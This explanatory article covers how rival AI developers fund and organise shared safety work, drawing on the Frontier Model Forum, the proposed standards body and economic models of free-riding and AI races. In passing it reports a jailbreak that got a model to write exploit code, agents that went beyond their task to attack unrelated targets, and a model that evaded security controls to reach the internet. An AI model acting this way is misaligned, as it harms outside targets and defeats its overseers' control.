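# How competing AI developers organise and pay for shared safety work

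## What competing AI developers share, and how the arrangements began

Shared safety work is safety work that competing artificial intelligence (AI) developers fund, carry out or use together. Most of these companies are frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Frontier developers include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, through its laboratory Google DeepMind; and a handful of others, among them Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. They compete hard for customers, staff and investment, but since 2023 they have also built a few arrangements for testing models, exchanging warnings and writing common rules. The developers that agree to contribute to a piece of shared safety work form a coalition, which can have as few as two members.

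A few terms recur in all of this work. A model evaluation tests what a model can do or how it tends to behave, such as whether it can find security holes in software or whether it deceives the people who give it instructions. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to make the model do what its developer meant to prevent. A safeguard is any measure the developer takes to prevent harm, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers, watching for suspicious accounts or limiting who gets access. A jailbreak is a request that gets round a safeguard.

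In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model then days old. By Anthropic's account, which TechCentral reported the following month, they simply asked the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. It identified vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic said in its defence that less capable models from its rivals would do the same. If so, several developers shared the weakness, and a warning would have been useful to all of them.

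### How the arrangements began

On 26 July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body for the safe development of frontier models. The announcement gave it four aims: to advance safety research, to identify good practice, to share knowledge with policymakers, academics and others, and to support uses of AI against society's largest problems (Anthropic, 2023). In the same text on Google's blog, *Frontier Model Forum*, the founders also promised work on technical evaluations and a public library of solutions.

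Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, wrote that the Forum might be the first true AI lobby. The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for trade associations, which may lobby, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* states that it does not. Member firms fund its work through fees, and their representatives sit on the board that oversees its executive director, Chris Meserole, so neither its funding nor its governance is independent of the companies whose models it is concerned with. Its present mandates are narrower than its founding aims. They cover best practices and standards, the science of frontier safety, and information sharing, with most attention on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats.

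Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on 20 May 2024, according to the Forum's own news list. That made six members, and the Forum named the same six in May 2026. *Membership*, published by the Forum, says a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, publish guidelines for assessing their risks, and have review processes that can delay or suspend a release. It must also support outside safety research and commit to at least three years of financial contributions.

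The Forum counts a model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months, so a developer can trail the leader by some months and still qualify. In July 2026, TechCentral described xAI as the only major frontier developer outside the Forum. No Chinese company belongs to it either, though TechCentral judged that DeepSeek and Zhipu AI were closing in on the frontier.

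Also in May 2024, 16 companies made a wider and looser promise at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not control or mitigate (Data Center Knowledge, 2024). In March 2025 the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models.

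Events in mid-2026 strained these arrangements. Days after Fable 5 launched, and after the Amazon jailbreak, the US commerce secretary placed the model and a sister model under export controls. Anthropic switched both off worldwide and restored access two weeks later, after a negotiation that it said had no rules or protocol. Then a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) went beyond their assignment and attacked unrelated targets. People now associate that episode with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and code. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* adds that similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere.

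Both episodes contributed to discussion of a common body with stronger powers than the Forum. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, had proposed one in July, and the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the idea within a day. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers should improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. Three days later OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026). Its working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. By the end of September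 the large developers had also signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

The most recent turn came on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all spoke within hours of one another. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, set the statements side by side:

- **Anthropic.** Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on the use of AI to build better AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. An embedded evaluator is an outside tester who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's.
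- **OpenAI.** In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each successive threshold.
- **Google DeepMind.** Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI.

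Anthropic also acted alone, moving the start of pre-training (the first and largest stage of building a model) for its next model from November to January. It also began an experimental 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Amodei's proposal for Congress, as VandeHei and Allen describe it, includes a wait of 60 to 90 days. The company may have other reasons for starting small, but the difference suggests that a developer will give up much less by itself than it would if its rivals had to do the same.

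VandeHei and Allen write that these statements came eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, with no new law and no real enforcement in between. They also report that David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture because large developers can absorb the fixed costs of such rules and start-ups cannot. The Forum faced similar suspicion in 2023, and the objection also applies to voluntary standards if customers or governments come to insist on them.

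### Two developers, an industry body or a government tester

The channel developers use for shared safety work determines who sees what. When two developers work together directly, each gives a rival access to something of its own. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a paper on US competition law, favours direct collaboration for deep work. He argues that it allows binding commitments and a hands-on exchange of expertise and resources, whereas a body like the Forum is better suited to general principles, joint communication on policy and some sharing of information. This is his judgement, and he does not compare results. His only example of direct collaboration is the 2025 tests between OpenAI and Anthropic.

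An industry body reaches more companies with one set of rules. The Frontier Model Forum set up legal and technical arrangements that let six rivals exchange sensitive findings without giving away intellectual property or breaching competition law. Otherwise, each pair of companies would have to repeat that work. The trade-off is a narrow scope. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes the limits as deliberate and credits the first year of sharing with concrete safety improvements at member firms, but it gives no count or example of them, so outsiders have to take the improvements on trust.

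A developer that works with a government tester deals with an official body and need not show its rivals anything. Such testers include the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Other developers benefit only if the tester passes on what it learns or holds everyone to the same tests. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that people in the industry doubt CAISI has the expertise and money to examine the newest models properly. A government also has powers that rivals lack, as Anthropic learned in June, and a company may consider those powers before volunteering bad news.

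The Forum's brief separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of findings, usually voluntary and in more than one direction. Incident reporting is formal notice to an authority that a defined event has happened, usually because the law requires it. Incident response means containing an incident, repairing the damage and recovering. The Forum argues that companies will limit what they share if voluntary sharing exposes them to reporting duties. This argument suits the Forum's members, who would rather not have broad reporting duties, but the incentive it describes is real.

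### The forms cooperation can take

Felstead lists seven forms of cooperation between frontier developers in general terms, without working out what a contract for each would look like. The table pairs each form with the nearest public example as of early December 2026.

| Form | What the developers do | Nearest public example |
|---|---|---|
| Testing each other's models | Write and run standard evaluations together, or red-team one another's models | The OpenAI–Anthropic tests of summer 2025 |
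| Sharing incidents | Tell one another about accidents and near-misses | No regular exchange; the Forum's 2025 agreement covers vulnerabilities and threats, with no separate category for incidents |
| Sharing methods | Exchange evaluation metrics, good practice and techniques for making models behave as intended | The Forum's workshops, and its technical reports on safety frameworks, a series it began in April 2025 |
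| Pooling computing power | Give one another access to computing power for safety work | None; the Forum's AI Safety Fund, which made its first research grants in April 2024, supplies money to independent researchers |
| Building test models together | Create models jointly for use in safety evaluations | None |
| Agreeing to pause | Stop development when a model crosses a set safety threshold | No joint pause; the Seoul pledge of May 2024 comes closest |
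| Setting standards | Develop and adopt open technical standards for safety | The Forum's work on best practices; SAFA, still in preparation |

Companies may do more in private than they announce. Felstead noted in 2025 that the public knew little about how the Forum's sharing worked, and the Forum has since published only the categories of information and the permitted uses. Still, the gaps in the table seem to reflect how much a company would have to give up. Sharing a method or a warning takes mostly staff time. Lending computing power means giving up something every developer is short of, building a model together would show a rival how a company builds its models, and pausing means losing time in the AI race.

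Pausing is the form of shared safety work with the widest gap between promises and practice. The Seoul signatories promised to hold back a model whose risks they could not control, but each company judges for itself when to do so. Each pause in 2026 was a single company's decision. OpenAI halted much of its training and evaluation in September, after an internal model got round security controls and reached the internet without permission. It said the halt hurt its competitive position, and it now wants common standards so that companies that take longer over testing do not fall behind faster ones, as Business Standard reports.

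### Who benefits, and who pays

Shared safety work can produce what economists call public goods and club goods. A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they paid for it. A red-teaming method that one developer publishes is an example, because any other developer can use it without leaving less for others. A club good can also be used by many at once, but members can exclude outsiders. Warnings under the Forum's 2025 agreement are club goods, because all six members can act on the same warning and outsiders never see it. The same piece of work can produce both kinds of good. A member that uses a private warning to fix a flaw in its model also protects people with no connection to the Forum.

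Free-riding is benefiting from others' contributions without contributing. A developer outside the Forum can read its published reports without paying its fees, but not every outsider is a free-rider, because a company can do and publish its own safety work. A member could in principle free-ride too, since the sharing agreement is voluntary, by collecting the others' warnings and sending few in return. Members can also differ over how far cooperation should go. Meta belongs to the Forum, but ETV Bharat reports that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to answer for the safety of its own products.

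## The incentives to contribute and to free-ride

A developer can want shared safety work done and still prefer that its rivals pay for it. As a made-up example, suppose five developers can each put $100 million into a shared safety programme, and every dollar spent returns 30 cents to each of the five, perhaps through avoided accidents or cheaper testing.

A developer that pays alone spends $100 million and gets back $30 million, although its money returns $150 million to the five developers combined. If all five pay, each gets back $150 million and nets $50 million. If one stays out, the other four supply $400 million, which returns $120 million to each of the five. The developer that stayed out nets the full $120 million, while each developer that paid nets $20 million.

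| Developers that pay | Net for each payer | Net for each non-payer | Net for all five together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $0 | $0 |
| 1 | −$70M | $30M | $50M |
| 2 | −$40M | $60M | $100M |
| 3 | −$10M | $90M | $150M |
| 4 | $20M | $120M | $200M |
| 5 | $50M | – | $250M |

A developer that pays makes the group $50 million better off and itself $70 million worse off, whatever the others do. If all five refuse to pay for this reason, each forgoes the $50 million it would have gained had they all paid. More generally, suppose there are *n* developers and each dollar spent returns *r* dollars to each of them. A contribution benefits the group when *n* × *r* is above 1, but it benefits the contributor only when *r* is above 1. With five developers, free-riding is therefore a problem when each developer's return per dollar spent is between 20 cents and a dollar.

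Three payers would each lose $10 million, so a coalition needs at least four members for them to do better than they would with no programme. The table also leaves out benefits to the public. Some safety work would be worth its cost to society even if the five developers could not recover that cost between them, but they will not agree to fund work on which they would lose money overall.

### How the efforts combine

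The example assumes that contributions add up. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed how much changes when they do not. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies Hirshleifer's three cases to computer systems, whose reliability may depend on the sum of several people's efforts, on the best single effort or on the weakest one. Varian illustrates the cases with a city's defences. Every builder adds to the strength of a wall, but attackers may come over at its lowest point, and if the city has several walls, only the highest may matter.

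Threat intelligence, meaning reports about attackers and their methods, comes close to being the sum of what each developer contributes. Each developer sees the attacks on its own models, so each report adds information. The problem here is free-riding, which is more severe in Varian's model than in the table. He assumes that extra effort does less and less good, so each party stops when further effort would cost it more than it gains. The party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost then does all the work. Adding more parties of the same kind does not change the total effort, even though the ideal total rises because more parties benefit. Developers are unlikely to divide the work quite so unevenly, because they see different attacks and one firm's reports cannot fully replace another's.

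A good test suite is closer to the case where the best single effort serves everyone. Suppose one developer builds a suite for $100 million and each of the five gains $30 million from using it, for a combined net gain of $50 million. If a second developer spends another $100 million on an equally good suite that adds nothing, the five lose $50 million overall. The developers therefore risk duplicating work, but they also risk having no suite if everyone waits for someone else to build it. They can avoid both problems by paying for one suite together, at $20 million each for $30 million of benefit. Felstead cites less redundant work as a reason for developers to share their methods, but also argues that joint testing avoids blind spots peculiar to one laboratory. A second suite is therefore still useful if it catches flaws that the first misses.

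Containment means keeping a model or an agent within the limits its developer has set, and the weakest effort can determine how safe everyone is. When OpenAI's agents attacked unrelated targets in 2026, better containment at other developers would not have protected those targets. In the example, suppose each developer gains $150 million if all five spend $100 million each on containment, and nothing if any one spends nothing. A developer that holds back now saves $100 million but loses $150 million, so it has no reason to free-ride.

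If full containment is worth only $80 million to one of the five developers, that developer will not spend $100 million on it, and the other four each lose their $50 million gain. The four would be better off paying a little over $20 million of its cost between them. In Varian's terms, the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level of containment for everyone. A larger group is more likely to include a party with very high costs, so containment tends to get worse as the group grows, unless its members are all alike.

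Even willing developers can get stuck at a low level of effort, because none gains by doing more than the least careful one. Varian finds that this problem disappears if the parties act in turn and can see what the others have done. The first can then set a high level and expect the rest to match it, up to the level that the least interested party would accept. Where efforts add up, going first can instead reduce total effort, since a party that visibly does nothing may leave all the work to the others.

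The best legal rule also depends on how efforts combine. Where they add up, Varian would hold liable whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. For the weakest-link case, he favours a negligence rule, under which a party pays only if it fell short of a set standard of care. The standard also gives everyone the same level to aim for, so an agreed minimum for containment could be useful even before a court applied it.

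Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested these predictions in experiments where players contributed in turn. The results strongly confirmed the theory that free-riding should be lowest when the smallest contribution determines the outcome and highest when the largest one does. They also note that people free-ride far less in practice than traditional theory predicts. Companies with shareholders and close rivals may behave differently from players in a laboratory, so the ranking of the cases probably applies to AI developers better than the low level of free-riding does.

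Real safety work often combines these cases, as Varian says many systems do. A developer with good containment avoids its own accidents whatever its rivals do, so it has some reason to act alone.

### What a contribution does for a rival

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, gave an early statement of the problem for AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that speed is worth more to a company in a race, so competition can push safety spending below the level the companies themselves would prefer. This happens only if being first brings at least a moderate advantage, and they acknowledged that AI may not offer one.

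They model two companies that can each cooperate, by keeping up an acceptable level of spending on safety, or defect. A company cooperates if

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

Here *p* is how likely a developer thinks the other is to cooperate. Its payoff is *a* if both cooperate, *b* if only it does, *c* if only the other does and *d* if neither does. Cooperation therefore becomes more attractive with more trust (higher *p*), a larger shared gain (higher *a*), a smaller loss from cooperating alone (higher *b*), a smaller gain from defecting alone (lower *c*) or a worse outcome when both defect (lower *d*).

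The same condition applies to contributions to shared work if one developer treats the other four as a block that either pays or does not. When contributions add up, the figures in millions of dollars are *a* = 50, *b* = −70, *c* = 120 and *d* = 0. Paying then leaves the developer $70 million worse off than not paying at every value of *p*, so more trust cannot make it worthwhile and the payoffs have to change. In the containment example, *b* is −100, *c* and *d* are both zero, and paying is worthwhile once *p* is above two-thirds. Trust can make the difference here, but the threshold is high. A developer that is 90% sure of each of the other four, taken separately, is only about 66% sure of all of them, which is just too low for it to pay. Askell and colleagues add that cooperation is generally easier in repeated dealings than in a single round.

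In the example so far, a rival's gain does a developer no harm, but real developers compete for the same customers. If each dollar of benefit to a rival costs a developer 25 cents in lost business, the developer still gains 30 cents for every dollar it contributes, but it also loses 30 cents because its four rivals gain $1.20 between them. It would then have no reason to share even a finding that had cost nothing to produce. This concern is weaker when a result helps everyone equally, because no developer's competitive position changes. Askell and colleagues list an unwarranted focus on relative gains among the misconceptions that hinder cooperation. Still, a leading developer has sound commercial reasons to worry about results that help the others catch up.

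Much safety work improves the product. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the example of hallucinations, the false claims that language models present as fact. The company that solved them would gain a large competitive advantage, so each company has equally strong reasons to work on them and to keep a solution to itself. Because work to prevent rare catastrophes wins few customers, companies spend too little on it but also lose less by sharing the results.

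Sharing can also reveal what a developer can build. For example, competitors can learn how capable an unreleased model is from a warning that it can break into computer systems. Askell and colleagues found joint research between AI organisations fairly limited in 2019, partly because code, data and results were hard to separate from product plans and company infrastructure. Managers could also be reluctant to publish early or at all. Developers now have more ways to share, but the overlap between research and products has probably grown as the same models have become the companies' main source of income.

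### Private reasons to pay

The free-riding model understates what a developer gains from its own safety spending if customers, courts, regulators and staff reward care. Drug companies also profit from speed, and Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason they do not race to the bottom on safety is that liability, regulation and market forces already make them bear much of the cost of failure. They add that technology workers care about the effects of what they build. In the five-developer example, each of these pressures raises a developer's 30-cent return on each dollar it spends. If together they raised that return above a dollar, every developer would pay without any agreement.

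Askell and colleagues doubt that customers, liability law and regulators put that much pressure on AI companies to build safe systems. Buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is. Many of the people an accident would harm are not customers, and the damage could exceed what the company or its insurer can pay. Regulators also find the risks hard to measure, and companies can move to another country to avoid regulation.

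Trout asked which companies could survive an unexpected liability of $20 billion. Based on their finances in 2025, he judged that the largest technology companies could and that several start-ups might not. He concluded, however, that this limit on what companies can pay was not the main problem. He did not expect the heads of OpenAI or xAI to act very differently if their companies had to hold that much cash against an accident. He thought the race for market share mattered more, because it rewards work on frequent, visible faults rather than on preventing rare disasters.

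Trout's evidence for neglect includes press reports that leading companies had rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or run them only after release. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. The survey records opinions rather than spending, and the press reports predate most of the arrangements of 2026. Trout recommends compulsory insurance against catastrophes, and he works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the paper.

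Trout distinguishes refining established methods from exploratory research, a distinction that is useful whatever one thinks of insurance. Companies have put plenty of effort into refining methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Trout expects them to do too little exploratory research, because it costs a lot up front and others can copy the ideas. A shared fund would therefore make more difference to exploratory research than to work that soon improves a company's products.

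### One firm's accident, everyone's reputation

Another private reason to contribute is that a serious accident at one developer could damage them all. Customers often know more about an industry's reputation than about the quality of a particular product, and after a disaster, a government may restrict every company in the field. Trout's main precedent is nuclear power. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, American plant operators came to see themselves as "hostages of each other". They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and shares good practice.

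That accident also shows the limits of shared reputation as a motive for improving safety. Since 1975 US law had required nuclear operators to share the losses from a major accident above a certain amount, but they would pay only after the accident. Trout observes that they built no effective body for policing one another until after Three Mile Island. When the plant's owner then sued the manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to come out, and other plant owners pressed for a settlement that would stop the disclosures and protect the industry's reputation.

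An industry's good reputation is a public good, so each developer has an incentive to free-ride on it. A careless developer keeps all the money it saves on safety but bears only part of the damage to the industry's reputation. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, a paper in the *Strategic Management Journal*, argues that industry reputation increasingly depends on the weakest firm. If so, careful developers have reason to help or press the careless one to improve.

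Trout also describes a danger that good intentions would not remove, the "unilateralist's curse". When many well-meaning actors decide separately and with imperfect knowledge, the chance grows that one of them will misjudge the risk and do something harmful. So even developers with no interest in profit have a reason to compare findings before they act.

Other industries offer some evidence on how much one firm's accidents harm other firms. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that this harm increased in the US chemical industry after a major crisis, and decreased after the industry formed a self-regulatory body. Such a body can reduce the harm by making plants safer or by making its members look safer. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (2004) describes how American chemical firms started the Responsible Care programme in 1989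 to improve the industry's reputation. Askell and colleagues report that experts generally consider the programme less successful than INPO, perhaps because a government regulator backs INPO.

When an airline has a crash, rivals that fly many of the same routes might gain passengers from it, but all airlines might suffer if people fly less. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, studied the share prices of airlines that had not crashed and found support for both effects. Ho, Qiu and Tang (2013), in *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?*, found that rivals' share prices also fall after large disasters. Rivals seem to gain a little after crashes with few deaths.

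The losses do not fall evenly either. According to *Mutual forbearance representativeness heuristic and airline safety*, which covers 1984 to 1997, other large carriers did not gain passengers after a crash at a large carrier, but small carriers lost them. If AI followed this pattern, a leading developer might suffer little from another leader's accident while smaller companies lost business. The leaders, who have the most money for shared safety work, would then have less reason than smaller companies to pay for it.

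The evidence supports the shared-reputation argument for large accidents but gives it little support for small ones, which may even benefit a rival. The events of 2026 fit this pattern only roughly. The incident with OpenAI's rogue agents helped start talks about an industry-wide standards body. But after the Fable 5 jailbreak, the US government restricted only Anthropic's models, although Anthropic said rival models had the same weakness. A developer that expected a competitor to be penalised would have had little reason to spend money on preventing such a jailbreak.

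### Deciding what to pool

Four questions help to sort the work that developers should pool from the work to leave to each firm:

1. Would a developer pay for this alone? If its own gain covers the cost, as it often will for fewer hallucinations, pooling adds negotiation and little safety.
2. Do the developers' combined gains exceed the cost? If they do not, even a perfect agreement will not fund the work, and the case for it rests on public money or a legal duty.
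3. How do the efforts combine? If they add up, members need a way to tie benefits to contributions. If the best one serves everyone, they should pay for it together and share the result. If the weakest sets the level, they need a common minimum and a way to bring the laggard up to it.
4. What would a rival gain or learn? If a finding exposes how a model works or what the next one can do, the developers may need to share a narrower version of it or send it through an intermediary.

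Tests for rare catastrophic misuse are a strong candidate for pooling, since they attract few customers and one good suite can serve several developers. Threat reports are too, if members can share the warning without revealing details of their own systems. Training methods that make a model more useful as well as safer should mostly be left to individual firms. Each developer must handle containment of its own systems, but the minimum containment standard and help for developers who fall below it are worth funding jointly.

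## How many members a coalition should have

The number of developers racing to build the most capable AI is easy to confuse with the number that have agreed to work together on safety. Five developers that test their models together are still competing with each other, and if two of them leave the coalition, the number of competitors stays the same. Evidence that races are safer with fewer competitors therefore supports mergers, but does not show that coalitions should be small.

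### More rivals in the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e*, enmity, ranges from 0 (the team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

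If no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, each settles on the safety level

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or on full safety if that figure is above 1. A team that cuts its safety slightly gains a better chance of winning, and in this model the gain is the same however many rivals it has. What it loses is some safety in the cases where it would have won anyway. With more teams those cases are rarer, so recklessness costs each team less.

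The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams and to five.

| What each team knows | *μ* | Enmity | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| Everyone's capability | 1 | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Only its own capability | 1 | 0.5 | 56% | 72% |
| Only its own capability | 6 | 0.5 | 2.1% | 0.5% |

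More teams usually mean more danger, but the last row is an exception. When *μ* is high, capability decides the race and cutting corners gains little. If teams also know only their own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

Safety in the formula depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so halving the enmity helps as much as halving the number of teams. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims, as well as mergers, and Felstead cites their result in arguing for collaboration between laboratories. In the model, however, the risk rises from 50% to 67% when two teams with an enmity of 1 learn each other's capabilities, because a leader with a close rival cuts corners to stay ahead. A coalition's joint tests would give rivals that kind of information.

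This model assumes that the race has one winner, that each team chooses its level of safety once, and that only the winner's choice matters. Real developers release one AI model after another, and OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets before any developer had won the race. Several theoretical models from 2026 relax some of these assumptions.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. As the number of firms grows, each shifts resources towards speed. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explained in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (UChicago News) that a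 catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI in this model, but when there are few firms it can also make the outcome safer, because they put some of the extra resources into safety.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a similar race. Two laboratories put 11% of their computing power into making models more capable and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. With three laboratories, the figures rise to 50% and 75%, and with four or five, to 95% and 81%. Most of the increase in risk comes with the third laboratory. If three laboratories all follow a common rule on research spending, however, the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%, so in this model a binding rule reduces the risk far more than removing a competitor does.

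These percentages depend on Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% starting risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model so that three racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on research. If the starting risk is 25%, the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. Gan also assumes that the industry produces the same hazard at a given speed, however many laboratories there are. When Gan instead gives each laboratory its own fixed hazard, extra rivals can make each one slow down, but in every case tried, total risk still rises as the number of laboratories grows from one to five.

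The two papers differ on what happens when a single developer slows down on its own. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect its rivals to slow down too, provided the commitment is credible. In Gan's main scenario, one laboratory cuts its research to the level of the common rule, and its two rivals slow only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the common rule would bring. If the laboratory makes a smaller cut, its rivals slow down when the prize for winning is large compared with what each laboratory will keep anyway, and speed up when it is small.

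A race can occur even with only two competitors. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Both firms are exposed to disaster whenever the leader's capability gets ahead of that knowledge. The firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high, the leader waits for safety knowledge to catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can sustain itself, and which one occurs depends on the firms' expectations.

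Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, which seems to contradict the older model's warning about information. The results differ because firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to each other. A firm that sees its rival speeding up can do the same, so a firm gains less by cheating. Developers deal with one another year after year, so this model is the better guide to an agreement on pace. The older result is more relevant to a final sprint in which there is no time left to respond.

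### Who joins when nobody can be forced to

Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that the larger a group is, the further it will fall short of providing the public goods its members want. Each member of a large group gets a small share of the benefit, and organising many members is costly. In a small group, one member may gain so much that it pays for the good alone, and the smaller members then get it for nothing.

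No authority can force a country to sign a treaty, so environmental economists in the 1990s studied which coalitions would be stable, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment*, found that stable coalitions tend to be small. Barrett (1994) modelled both a single decision and countries dealing with each other indefinitely, and similarly found that treaties achieve little in either case when many countries share the resource. AI developers are in a similar position as long as no law obliges them to cooperate.

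The earlier example of five developers shows why. Suppose each contribution costs 1 unit ($100 million, as before) and returns *r* units to every developer, in the coalition or not. Outsiders contribute nothing. Members choose what is best for them as a group, so *k* members contribute only if *k* × *r* is greater than 1.

| | Return of 0.3 | Return of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Members in the stable coalition | 4 | 2 |
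| Gain for each member | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| What a member gets if it leaves | 0 | 0 |
| Gain for each outsider | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| What an outsider gets if it joins | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Total gain for all five developers | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Total gain if all five contributed | 2.5 | 10 |

With a return of 0.3, three members would lose money, as before, so they would stop contributing. A coalition of four therefore collapses if anyone leaves, and the leaver's gain falls from 0.2 to zero. But a member that left a coalition of five would raise its gain from 0.5 to 1.2, because the other four would still find it worthwhile to contribute.

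When the return is 0.6, two members are enough to make contributions worthwhile. A third member would gain 1.2 by leaving, because the other two would carry on, but only 0.8 by staying. The stable coalition is always the smallest one worth having, because only in that coalition would the work end if any member left. Doubling the value of the work therefore halves the coalition, and the developers achieve 40% of the possible gain instead of 80%.

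Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, formally proved Olson's idea for a linear game of this kind and found that what counts as "small" depends on the problem. Three countries may be too many, or 200 may be few enough. In the example, a coalition of 200 would be stable if each contribution returned barely more than one two-hundredth of its cost to each member, but the members would then gain little from cooperating. An agreement with many signatories may therefore require little of them. The FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, raised this doubt about the 1992 climate and biodiversity conventions, which about 150 countries each signed. It asked whether the texts achieved full cooperation or merely wrote down what countries would have done anyway.

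The example treats all developers as equals, but they differ in size. Suppose one large developer gets back 0.6 from each contribution of 1 and the other four get 0.3 each. The large developer and two others then get back 1.2 in total from each contribution, so three members are enough. The two smaller members would each lose 0.1, but the large one gains 0.8 and can easily make up their losses. This is close to what Olson expected, with the largest beneficiary contributing more than its share. A coalition without the largest developers would need more members to get started.

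A developer can also join a coalition without following its rules. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that developers must gain more from following the rules than from secretly breaking them. The stability conditions assume that members keep their agreements, so they describe the best case.

### Making a larger coalition hold

Shutting non-members out of the benefits changes the calculation most. If outsiders get nothing from the coalition's work, a developer that leaves a coalition of five loses 0.5 when the return is 0.3 and 2.0 when it is 0.6, so all five stay. Partial exclusion can also be enough. With a return of 0.3, five members stay together as long as an outsider gets no more than about 42% of the benefit that members get from the same work. With a return of 0.6, the limit is about 83%. More valuable work therefore becomes the easiest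 to organise, although it kept the fewest members when outsiders shared fully in its benefits.

Developers outside a coalition still benefit if its work lowers the risk of catastrophe or improves the industry's reputation, but the coalition can deny them its test suites, private warnings and shared computing power. It can therefore attract members by offering such benefits only to developers that accept duties whose benefits go to everyone.

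Project Glasswing is a consortium of 40 large firms that get access to an advanced AI model to secure their own systems. ProMarket notes that members can find and fix their weaknesses before their rivals can, but argues that a court might treat the arrangement as a joint refusal to deal with outsiders, which could be illegal outright under US antitrust law. Excluding firms can also defeat the purpose of shared safety work, because an outsider that never hears about a jailbreak leaves its users exposed to it.

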